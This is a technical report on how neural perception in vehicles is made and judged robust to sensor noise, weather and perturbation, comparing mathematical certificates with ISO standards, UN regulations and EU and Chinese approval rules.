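# Certifying neural perception in vehicles against sensor noise and perturbation

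## Neural perception, sensor perturbation and two meanings of certification

A modern vehicle's perception software uses neural networks, which are programs trained on examples, to estimate lanes, objects and distances from the signals of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). These signals are always imperfect because electronics add noise, fog and rain scatter light, and dirt settles on lenses. An attacker can also alter a road sign so that a network misclassifies it. Anyone who wants to put such a vehicle on the road has to show that it stays safe under these conditions. "Certification" can mean either a mathematical proof that a network's output changes little under a bounded disturbance or an authority's approval of a vehicle for sale or use. How much the proof helps towards the approval is an open question, largely because the network is only one of many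 components that the vehicle's safety depends on.

### From light to brakes

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on vehicle camera security, describes the first steps in producing a camera image. Light passes through one or more lenses onto the image sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. The elements cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters, most often the Bayer pattern, which has one red, one blue and two green filters in every block of four. A readout circuit then converts the measurements to numbers, line by line in many sensors.

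An image signal processor turns these numbers into a picture. It subtracts the reading that the sensor gives in total darkness, corrects defective pixels, fills in the two missing colours at each pixel (demosaicing), sharpens the result and often compresses it. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, describes these steps. Several of them change the noise before it reaches the network. Sharpening amplifies fine detail, including noise, and demosaicing can spread an error from one pixel to its neighbours. Adding random grain to a finished image, a common laboratory test, therefore only roughly approximates noise that starts at the sensor.

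A small system called SMIRK serves as the example from here on. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the full design of this pedestrian emergency braking system, which runs in a driving simulator with one radar and one camera of 752 by 480 pixels. At 80 metres, the outer limit in SMIRK's requirements, an adult is only about 20 pixels tall in the camera image. When the radar detects an object, a short program calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera frame goes to the detector, a network that draws boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score. A second network checks whether the frame resembles the training data, a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections such as flying pedestrians, and the brake manager sends its signal.

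SMIRK's only manoeuvre is braking. A vehicle that drives itself needs more stages, starting with a tracker, which links detections from successive frames into a single object with a path and a speed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the stages that classically follow: prediction of where other road users will go, planning of a trajectory, and control, which converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. It also describes the industry's move from this design to end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, as Tesla's system has done since 2024. Such networks may not output boxes and tracks separately, leaving engineers fewer places to measure errors.

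*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a mean delay of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a vehicle running Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving stack. A car at 40 miles per hour travels more than nine metres in that time. Passing messages between programs took about 370 of those milliseconds. A faster messaging layer cut the total delay to 290 milliseconds and shortened the emergency stopping distance by about four metres, without any improvement to the neural networks.

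### Units, layers and activations

The detector receives an image as a long list of numbers. A unit multiplies some of these numbers by weights set in training, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

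A layer is a group of units that work in parallel, and its activations are the input to the next layer. Networks that process images usually use convolutional layers, in which one set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a grid of activations called a channel. In these layers, "unit" refers to a channel. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a fairly small convolutional network to drive a real car. It has five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which each unit takes input from every activation in the previous layer.

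A ReLU unit can magnify a disturbance on one image and block it on another. For example, a unit with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 turns inputs of 0.6 and 0.4 into 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, which the ReLU passes unchanged. If noise raises the first input by 0.1, the activation rises to 0.5, a change twice the size of the disturbance. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.4, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is zero, and the same noise leaves it at zero. Because the effect of noise depends on the image as well as the weights, a network's sensitivity can't be read directly from its weights.

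### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation changes the sensor signal but not the true scene. Its cause matters because different causes change the data in different ways.

Electronic noise is the graininess that arises as the sensor takes its measurement. Some of it comes from the light, because photons arrive at random. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (2025) lists this "shot noise" alongside the Gaussian noise that engineers use to simulate imperfect hardware. If a sensor element collects n photons on average, the count typically varies by about √n, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Images taken in low light are therefore noisier as well as dimmer.

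Environmental degradation (fog, rain, glare, darkness) depends on the scene in a way that electronic noise does not. To imitate bad weather for lidar, Lambertenghi and colleagues keep each point at distance d with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. If half the points remain at 50 metres, a quarter remain at 100. Distant objects, which a fast car most needs to detect early, therefore lose a larger share of their points than near ones.

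Faults and dirt also degrade camera images. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of camera degradation into manufacturing variation, ageing, usage, environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Its examples include misaligned lenses, scratches, an unsteady power supply and the curve of the windscreen. Unlike electronic noise, which changes from frame to frame, a scratch stays in the same place.

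Deliberate attacks differ in that someone has searched for a change that causes harm. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) surveys a decade of work on inputs that differ slightly from an ordinary image and still mislead a network. Attackers need not alter the software. Methods collected by Kühr and colleagues include printed stickers, projected images, lasers that blind the sensor, sound that disturbs a movable lens, and light timed to exploit the line-by-line readout. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably stable networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), such worst-case changes take fairly little computation to find and rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

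Vehicle safety standards usually deal with noise, weather, faults and dirt, and leave attacks to a separate cybersecurity process. Borg and colleagues kept security out of SMIRK's safety case because ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, excludes attacks. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, want to join the two analyses because attackers exploit the same sensitivity that causes failures in ordinary service. They are surely right about the network, but the likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate than the likelihood of fog, because engineers have weather records and no comparable record for attackers.

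### Robustness, and why it is not correctness

Write x for the original image, x′ for a perturbed version, and d(x, x′) for the distance between them. In the definition that Brau and colleagues give, a classifier f is ε-robust at x if

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

When the output is a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, requiring equality is too strict, so the condition becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for some tolerance τ. Either condition must hold for every image in the set, which mathematicians call a norm ball. A test tries only some of these images, and a single untested image that violates the condition makes the claim false.

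What a guarantee covers also depends heavily on how distance is measured. Suppose a frame of SMIRK's size has one brightness value per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening all 360,960 pixels by one grey level out of 255 is invisible. The largest change at any pixel (the ℓ∞ distance) is then 0.004, and the straight-line distance (ℓ2) is about 2.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, so it is a far larger change than the brightening under ℓ∞ but a smaller one under ℓ2. Thick fog changes a great many pixels by a large amount, which puts it far outside a small ball on either measure, so a guarantee for the small ball does not cover it.

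The definition compares the network's output on a perturbed image with its output on the original image, not with what is actually on the road. A detector that returns "no pedestrian" for every image is therefore perfectly robust for any ε, but useless. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong at x, a proof of stability guarantees only that it remains confidently wrong nearby. Proving correctness would require knowing the true scene at the moment of driving, which is what the network is there to estimate.

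Researchers therefore often report robust accuracy, the probability that a random input X with true label Y is both correctly classified and stable:

Acc(f, ε) = P[f(X) = Y and f is ε-robust at X].

This number is better, but it is measured on labelled test images, so it is only as reliable as those images are similar to the roads in question. A network trained on heavily distorted images may also be robust without there being any way to prove it. For a linear classifier, which is little more than a weighted sum and a threshold, the proof takes one line of algebra, but the disturbance it tolerates may be tiny.

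### Certificates and approvals

In the mathematical literature, a certificate is a guarantee that a particular network's output stays within tolerance for every input in a specified set. Some certificates hold with certainty and others with a stated confidence, depending on the method used to compute them.

Vehicle law uses "certify" in a different sense. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), whole-vehicle type-approval is the procedure by which an authority "certifies" that a type of vehicle satisfies the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) extends type-approval to single systems and components. The regulation's "certificate of conformity", however, comes from the manufacturer, who declares in it that a particular car matches the approved type. *New global rules clear the road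 for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A Council of the EU document describes the subject of the proposed regulation as "the approval of motor vehicles with regard to their automated driving systems".

To avoid confusion, this report uses "certificate" for the mathematical result and "approval" for the authority's decision. A certificate applies to a function over a set of inputs, and its proof can be correct even if that set leaves out most of what happens on a wet road. An authority approves a vehicle for use in traffic, and can do so without any theorem about the vehicle's neural network.

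### A missed pedestrian

All the evidence has the same gap between the model level and the system level. Model-level evidence, such as accuracy under noise or a certificate, covers only the network. System-level evidence shows how the vehicle behaves with its sensors, tracker, planner and brakes in place.

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 km/h, the top speed in SMIRK's design, towards a pedestrian standing in the road. Four seconds from impact, it is about 78 metres away. The detector misses the pedestrian in one frame out of five, including the first. At ten frames a second, that first miss delays braking by a tenth of a second, or about two metres. The car then brakes without interruption and, on dry asphalt, stops in roughly 30 metres. The detector's 80% accuracy is well short of SMIRK's target of 93% within 80 metres, yet the car stops more than 40 metres from the pedestrian. Borg and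 colleagues allowed for this by also setting a requirement on sequences. In 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated a comparable margin for a lidar system approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Their tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, braking must then lapse for about five more frames before a crash becomes unavoidable, so fewer than 14 missed frames cannot cause the collision.

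Whether such a margin is generous depends on why the misses occur. If each frame has an independent 20% chance of a miss, the probability that nine particular frames in a row all fail is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. If the cause persists, so that the detector misses one pedestrian in five for as long as that person is in view, the probability is 20%, even though the miss rate per frame is the same. Salay and colleagues draw this distinction for errors in locating a vehicle. Errors due to rain or snow can count as independent from frame to frame, while those due to a car's reflective surface recur.

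A good score on recorded data can also mislead. When Lambertenghi and colleagues added uniform noise to recorded lidar data, an average of 94% of the original detections remained across severity levels. When they applied the same kind of noise to a moving Volkswagen Passat, one run ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. During the road tests, vehicles disappeared from the detector's output and reappeared within a few frames, and the researchers think even such brief gaps can cause a crash.

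## What standards and approval rules require

Standards and approval rules both set requirements for neural perception in vehicles. Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Approval rules are law, and a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle that does not meet them. Both contain numbers, such as failure rates for hardware and the distance at which a car must detect what is ahead. But none of the international documents sets the tolerance τ from the previous section, the amount by which a network's output may change when its input is perturbed, so developers have to choose a value and defend it.

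### Faults, performance limits and AI

ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic safety in cars, covers malfunctions such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avert it. Serious hazards receive an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. For random hardware failures at level D, the target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Sensor noise does not count towards this rate, because a camera that delivers a grainy image at dusk is working as designed. A network that misses a pedestrian in that image has usually not malfunctioned either.

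ISO 21448 covers hazards of this sort. Its central term is the triggering condition, a feature of the situation that sets off dangerous behaviour, such as low sun reflected off a wet road. Developers search for triggering conditions, estimate the risk from each, and improve the function or restrict where it operates. They also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and gather evidence that the vehicle meets it. The standard does not specify how much noise or fog is tolerable, so Borg and colleagues had to set SMIRK's target of 93% detection themselves.

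ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows of them, and it requires the developer to show that few unknown hazards remain. Adding noise to recorded images helps only with hazards already identified. Developers find new ones through road driving, varied simulation or chance.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and builds on ISO 21448 for performance limits, adding a model for tracing an error back to its cause. It applies to AI that performs a vehicle function or serves as a safeguard for one, so it would cover both SMIRK's pedestrian detector and the second network that checks whether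 a frame resembles the training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 includes robustness among its safety-related properties but does not set a required level. According to its introduction, AI has so many uses in vehicles and changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements". Each project needs its own assurance argument, and the specification covers how to design metrics and thresholds and how to combine quantitative targets with qualitative reasoning. Hazard analysis is outside its scope. Engineers first establish at the vehicle level that, for example, braking late for a pedestrian is dangerous, then work out what the detector must achieve.

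One annex deals with the awkward task of identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. ISO 26262 has developers test software unit by unit, where a unit is the smallest piece of a program that they can test alone. A unit normally has a specification, for example that a function returns the time to collision for a given distance and speed. A single neuron or channel has none, because its weights came from training and nobody decided beforehand what it should output for a pedestrian. A developer can measure how strongly a channel reacts to noise but has no written requirement to judge it by.

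A sensitivity penalty is a term in the training objective that penalizes a network for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. It is better classed as a development measure, a category ISO covers in a clause and an annex. The developer would still have to explain in the assurance argument how the penalty reduces a risk on the road.

### Measuring the robustness of a network

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, which applies to neural networks in any industry, comes closest to a standard for robustness itself. Part 1 is an overview. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can yield certificates, and Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from samples. The version dated 8 December 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is a draft for comment and, according to its cover, may not yet be called an international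 standard.

The draft distinguishes several properties, including stability, sensitivity and reachability. A network is stable if its output stays the same under a specified perturbation. Sensitivity concerns whether the output stays within a certain neighbourhood. Stability and sensitivity correspond to the previous section's conditions for a classifier and for a quantity, respectively. Reachability concerns whether the decisions of a network that controls a system can lead that system into a given set of states, such as a collision. To test reachability, the developer needs sequences of inputs in which each input depends on what the system did before. The draft warns that sampling can miss the sequences that end badly, and recommends statistical methods only where the space of outputs is small.

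A developer following the draft first lists the perturbations the network is likely to encounter, with the type, intensity and justification for each. For a vehicle, this could mean breaking the environment down into weather, lighting and road conditions. The developer then tests the perturbations separately and in meaningful combinations. After moving the network to the vehicle's hardware, the developer must check it again, because that hardware may calculate with less precise numbers. Once the network is in service, the developer continues testing it on newly collected data against the same thresholds.

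The developer must set the thresholds before the assessment and justify them. Suppose a detector finds 93% of pedestrians in clean images and 88% in noisy ones. It counts as robust if the permitted drop is six percentage points, but not if it is four. The draft specifies neither limit. Fixing the limit in advance stops the developer from adjusting it to fit the result, but the developer can still choose a lenient one. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in clean images and 59% in noisy ones would pass under either limit, so a limit on the drop is of little use without a separate accuracy requirement.

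Some of the draft's measures describe how the network's output changes with its input. One method estimates a local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network magnifies a small change near a given input, and uses it to derive a lower bound on the change needed to alter a decision. Another measures the curvature of the network's output. ISO/IEC recommend both only for comparing models, never as an absolute assessment. A developer could therefore use such a measure to show that training with a sensitivity penalty produced a less sensitive network than training without it, but not to show that the network is robust enough. All the draft's measures assess the network's final output, so lower sensitivity in a channel counts only if it affects that output.

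Aviation guidance addresses the network more directly than the rules for cars do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance, and its 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes two kinds of stability. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data lead to a similar model, and a trained model is stable if small changes in its input lead to a similar output. EASA expects evidence of both, and of robustness in adverse conditions. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint process standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, also sets objectives for model stability. Neither document sets a universal limit on how much an output may change, because the acceptable change depends on how the aircraft uses the output.

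UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to make a safety case for the whole vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The standard lists many topics the argument should address, including degraded sensors and the weaknesses of machine learning, but it sets no minimum score for robustness or driving. An assessor judges whether the argument is complete and supported by the evidence, and the developer tracks indicators to check whether its assumptions hold on the road.

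### Regulation 157 and the distance a car must see

UN Regulation 157 includes numerical requirements for sensing. It governs automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the driver may look away but must take over on request. Engineers call this Level 3. A Level 4 system needs no driver to take over within the conditions for which it is designed. The text reproduced by MarkLines restricts automated lane keeping to roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While active, the system must "manage all situations including failures".

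The manufacturer declares how far ahead the car can detect the road and other traffic, and the regulation sets a minimum for that distance. The original text limited the speed to 60 km/h and required 46 metres. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, for which the minimum is 150 metres. If the car starts to brake half a second after detecting an obstacle at the minimum distance, it must decelerate at about 3.7 m/s² to stop in time from 60 km/h, and at about 4.9 m/s² from 130 km/h. Both rates require firm braking, but well short of an emergency stop on dry asphalt.

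Because no sensor reaches its full range in all weather, the manufacturer must equip the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to respond, for instance by slowing down, refusing to activate or handing control back to the driver. The same table of minimum distances pairs 75 metres with 90 km/h, which suggests that a car designed for 130 km/h would have to slow to about 90 km/h if fog halved its range. The manufacturer must also show that wear and ageing will not bring the range below the minimum during the vehicle's life, which is relevant to the scratched lenses and windscreens discussed in the previous section.

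A further threshold concerns the car's behaviour when another vehicle cuts in. Subject to some conditions, including that the other vehicle was visible beforehand, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula follows from ordinary mechanics. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared closes a further distance of v² / (2 × 6) before the two speeds match. Dividing by v turns this distance into a time, and the remaining 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of nearly 12 metres.

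Both numbers are requirements on the vehicle as a whole. A network has no detection range of its own, because the range also depends on the lens, the resolution, the mounting height and any other sensors that can see the same object. The cut-in formula does not limit how many frames the detector may miss. At ten frames a second, a detector that loses the other car for three or four frames has used up the 0.35-second allowance, but the vehicle still meets the requirement if it brakes hard enough to avoid the collision.

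### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 go well beyond lane keeping and cover any system that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its maker designed it. The rules take the form of two instruments with the same technical foundation because UN vehicle rules fall under two treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country may choose to turn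 into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It is still a draft in the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July 2026, which gives the parties to the 1958 Agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day, around the end of January 2027. UN News reported in June that the new rules would probably take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice is the better authority for Regulation 185. Working papers from the autumn already cite the regulation by number as though it were settled.

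Countries that have signed the 1998 Agreement are expected to start a national process for adopting Global Technical Regulation 26, and to give written reasons if they find they cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead preparing voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification, and is taking comments until July 2027.

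The January 2026 draft of the global regulation addresses degraded sensing only in broad terms. Sidley quotes duties to detect and respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task and not to cause a collision. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting. The draft requires no particular sensor and sets no quantitative performance requirement. The general benchmark is performance at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver", as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

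The evidence a manufacturer needs therefore depends largely on where it draws the boundary of the domain. If the domain includes dense fog, the safety case has to show that the car drives safely in it. If the domain excludes dense fog, the manufacturer needs less evidence about detection in fog but more evidence that the car recognises fog in time and falls back safely. A camera network that becomes unreliable without warning is a problem in both cases, but possibly a greater one when fog is excluded, because the car may not detect that it has left its domain.

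A separate, non-binding guidance document will help manufacturers and authorities interpret these duties. It may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules (*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that also follows UN work, reports that the November 2026 revision allows a system to combine live sensor data with other information, such as a map. A car could then presumably rely partly on stored lane geometry where snow hides the markings, provided that the safety case covers outdated maps.

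British officials have also asked whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the vehicle, as suppliers of tyres and glass can for their products. Their October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists benefits such as independent audits and fewer repeated assessments. The drawbacks are the difficulty of dividing the requirements between supplier and carmaker, the risk that a supplier withholds information, and unclear legal responsibility. The officials suggest keeping validation in the vehicle even if the supplier holds an approval. If a complete driving system must still be validated in the vehicle, the case for approving a perception network separately is even weaker, because the network is only one part of such a system.

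### European and Chinese rules

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. According to a recital in the regulation, automated driving systems are so complex that the manufacturer must supplement the performance requirements and tests with documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Manufacturers could at first register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year under these rules.

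The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 to begin allowing unlimited numbers of vehicles, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. The regulation limits the speed to 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. The tests use a "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space, and the car must stop before reaching it.

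The definition is nearly circular because the manufacturer specifies the object according to what its own system can detect. On its own, it would let a manufacturer whose cameras fail to detect small children specify a larger object. As a safeguard, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may add conditions to the test. It could therefore repeat the test in poor light or with a dirty lens, but the regulation does not specify how much degradation manufacturers should expect.

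China has gone further towards fixed requirements. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a three-step check: an assessment of the company's ability to assure safety, a review of its safety documents, and confirmatory tests by third parties on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation. The benchmark is again a competent and attentive human driver.

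China's representative told a UN meeting in January that the national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary of the March draft, mentions an annex with extra technical requirements for Level 3 driving on expressways and another for Level 4.

Counterpoint Research's *China Mandatory L3 L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving*, a prospectus for a market study, calls the requirements on detection range and fault tolerance stringent and argues that they favour combining several types of sensor over using cameras alone. However, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* (Ian from GCEV, 2026) points out that the June draft did not make lidar compulsory. As with Regulation 157, a required range applies to the car's sensing as a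 whole, so a proof that the detector tolerates small changes in pixel values would not show that the car meets it.

In November 2026 a Chinese standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles for comment, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. One covers requirements and tests for AI in driving systems, and another covers testing end-to-end designs. None of the six would be mandatory.

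### Safety cases or pass marks

In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the UN drafting group, told the vehicle forum that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to identify and control risks throughout a vehicle's life, and it is subject to audit. In-service reporting requires the manufacturer to investigate safety-relevant events on the road and report them to the authorities.

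The best reason for this choice is that no feasible list of tests covers all the situations a driverless car will meet. A track test might use one density of fog, one pedestrian and one speed. A manufacturer who knew these in advance could tune the network to them, so a pass would be little evidence of how the network performs in another density of fog. In a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why the chosen tests represent the whole operational design domain, and an assessor can challenge the explanation. The drafts also require evidence that simulators and other test environments are credible.

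There were practical reasons too. A safety case can serve under both the European system, in which authorities approve a vehicle before sale, and the American one, in which manufacturers declare that their own vehicles comply. The car industry's representative praised the texts for working under both. AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who register vehicles and license drivers, supported performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements. A rule that names no sensor or network design also stays usable when the technology changes.

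In-service reporting can reveal hazards that nobody tested for, but its value depends on good warning signs. The European Commission tested two on American driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These results are useful, but they come from cars driven by people, and a perception network that fails to detect a pedestrian may leave no warning sign in the car's own data.

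The main objection is that without common thresholds, two authorities can hold manufacturers to different standards. One might accept a safety case that tolerates a ten-point drop in detection in heavy rain, and another might reject it. Under the 1958 Agreement, other countries recognise the first country's approval, so its decision affects them too. Assessors also need enough expertise to find the weak point in a long argument written by people who know the system far better than they do. American law is a further obstacle because, according to Sidley, federal vehicle safety standards must be specific and objective.

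In September 2026 the United Kingdom also submitted a paper identifying gaps in Regulation 185, where some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. In October, Japanese officials expressed concern that end-to-end systems offer limited insight into their decisions, have poor reproducibility and make it difficult to find the cause of an accident. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both papers. The difficulties Japan described affect in-service reporting as much as the safety case, because a manufacturer can hardly correct a fault without finding its cause.

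The Netherlands has proposed going further in the direction the drafters chose. Its plan would require an audited AI management system covering data, model development, testing and monitoring, with no AI-specific product tests and no new approval for each model update. This would help manufacturers that update their software every few weeks. But retraining can change every weight in a network, and a robustness result for the old weights does not carry over to the new ones. Robustness has to be measured again to show whether the new network still works in rain, and a sound management process only makes it likely that someone will do this.

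Regulation 157 could serve as a middle course. Its detection distances and cut-in formula set common minimum requirements for the vehicle without prescribing a sensor or a network, and the manufacturer must justify everything beyond them. Consumer ratings can add pressure, as Euro NCAP's robustness layers do, but they do not decide approval. The UN parties may add more numerical requirements. Seven of them, including the EU, China and the United States, asked in November for a mandate to revise both new instruments, with the first drafts due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. A UN group on AI in vehicles also plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

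### The documents compared

| Document and status in December 2026 | What it governs | Degraded sensing | Numerical threshold | Where the duty falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, voluntary | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Only where a fault causes it | Hardware failure rates; none for noise | Process and vehicle electronics |
| ISO 21448, voluntary | Hazards that arise without a malfunction | Developer finds and treats triggering conditions | Developer sets the acceptance criterion | Process and vehicle function |
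| ISO/PAS 8800:2024, voluntary | AI in safety-related vehicle functions | Robustness is a safety-related property | Developer sets it | Process, with requirements on the AI component |
| ISO/IEC 24029, voluntary; part 3 a draft in December 2025 | Robustness of neural networks in any industry | Developer specifies and tests perturbations | Developer sets and justifies it | Network |
| UL 4600, voluntary | Safety case for autonomous products | The argument must address it | None | Vehicle and process |
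| EASA guidance and ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Evidence of model stability and robustness | Applicant sets it | Network and process |
| UN Regulation 157, in force | Automated lane keeping | Car must detect and respond to loss of range | 46 m at 60 km/h, rising to 150 m at 130 km/h | Vehicle |
| UN Regulation 185, draft open to objection until late January 2027 | Approval of automated driving systems | Safe driving within the declared domain | No strict pass/fail criteria; human-driver benchmark | Vehicle and process |
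| Global Technical Regulation 26, adopted as a template | Same systems, through national law | As for Regulation 185 | No quantitative performance requirement in the January draft | Vehicle and process |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force, amended March 2026 | Fully automated vehicles, with added rules for valet parking | Valet parking: manufacturer specifies the smallest object to detect | Valet parking: 30 km/h limit; authority sets pass criteria | Vehicle and process |
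| China's GB 44721-2026, mandatory from July 2027 | Level 3 and Level 4 systems, except parking | Safe driving within the domain; minimum-risk manoeuvres | Detection range, which Counterpoint Research call stringent | Vehicle and process |

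## Turning a sensor disturbance into a testable requirement

The requirement that a pedestrian detector "works in fog" is untestable because it doesn't specify how thick the fog is, how far away the pedestrian is, or how many misses are acceptable. The standards leave those decisions to the developer. To make them, the developer identifies the disturbance, describes how it changes the sensor data, and chooses a parameter, such as fog density, and a range for it. The developer then checks that range against weather measurements and decides how much worse the detector's output may become.

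### Listing the noise factors

Engineers call anything that makes a sensor deviate from its ideal behaviour a noise factor, so the term covers mud and loose mountings as well as electronic noise. *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella, 2020) lists 16 such factors for lidar, using the five categories that Shahbeigi and colleagues later applied to cameras, and records which part of the measurement each factor alters. For example, rain weakens the returning pulse and changes its travel time, while a badly fitted mounting changes the direction the laser fires. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022) identifies 30 factors for cameras, and *A noise analysis of 4D RADAR* (Chan, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues) provides a similar analysis for radars that also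 measure elevation.

Testing the factors one at a time is not enough. Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella took a scan from a lidar with 32 lasers, blocked five of them and simulated rain of 7 mm per hour. With either disturbance alone, a clustering program still found groups of points where the vehicles were, though often badly distorted ones. With both, most objects disappeared or became unrecognisable, even at 5 to 10 metres. The researchers used only one scan and chose the settings to do the most damage, so the result doesn't show how often such a failure would occur. But Li and colleagues also found, with a neural network and a camera, that the combined loss from an obstructed lens and a distorting windscreen did not equal the sum of the separate losses.

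Shahbeigi and colleagues give each camera factor a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and remove contradictory combinations. That leaves between 12 and 108 situations in each of the five categories, or 252 in all. Combining situations across categories would give about 81 million. The states are vague, and the definition for lens scratches is circular because a scratch counts as "low" if the network can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. Any network therefore meets a requirement to tolerate low scratches by definition. It would be better to define the state by something measurable on the lens, such as the share of light that the scratch scatters.

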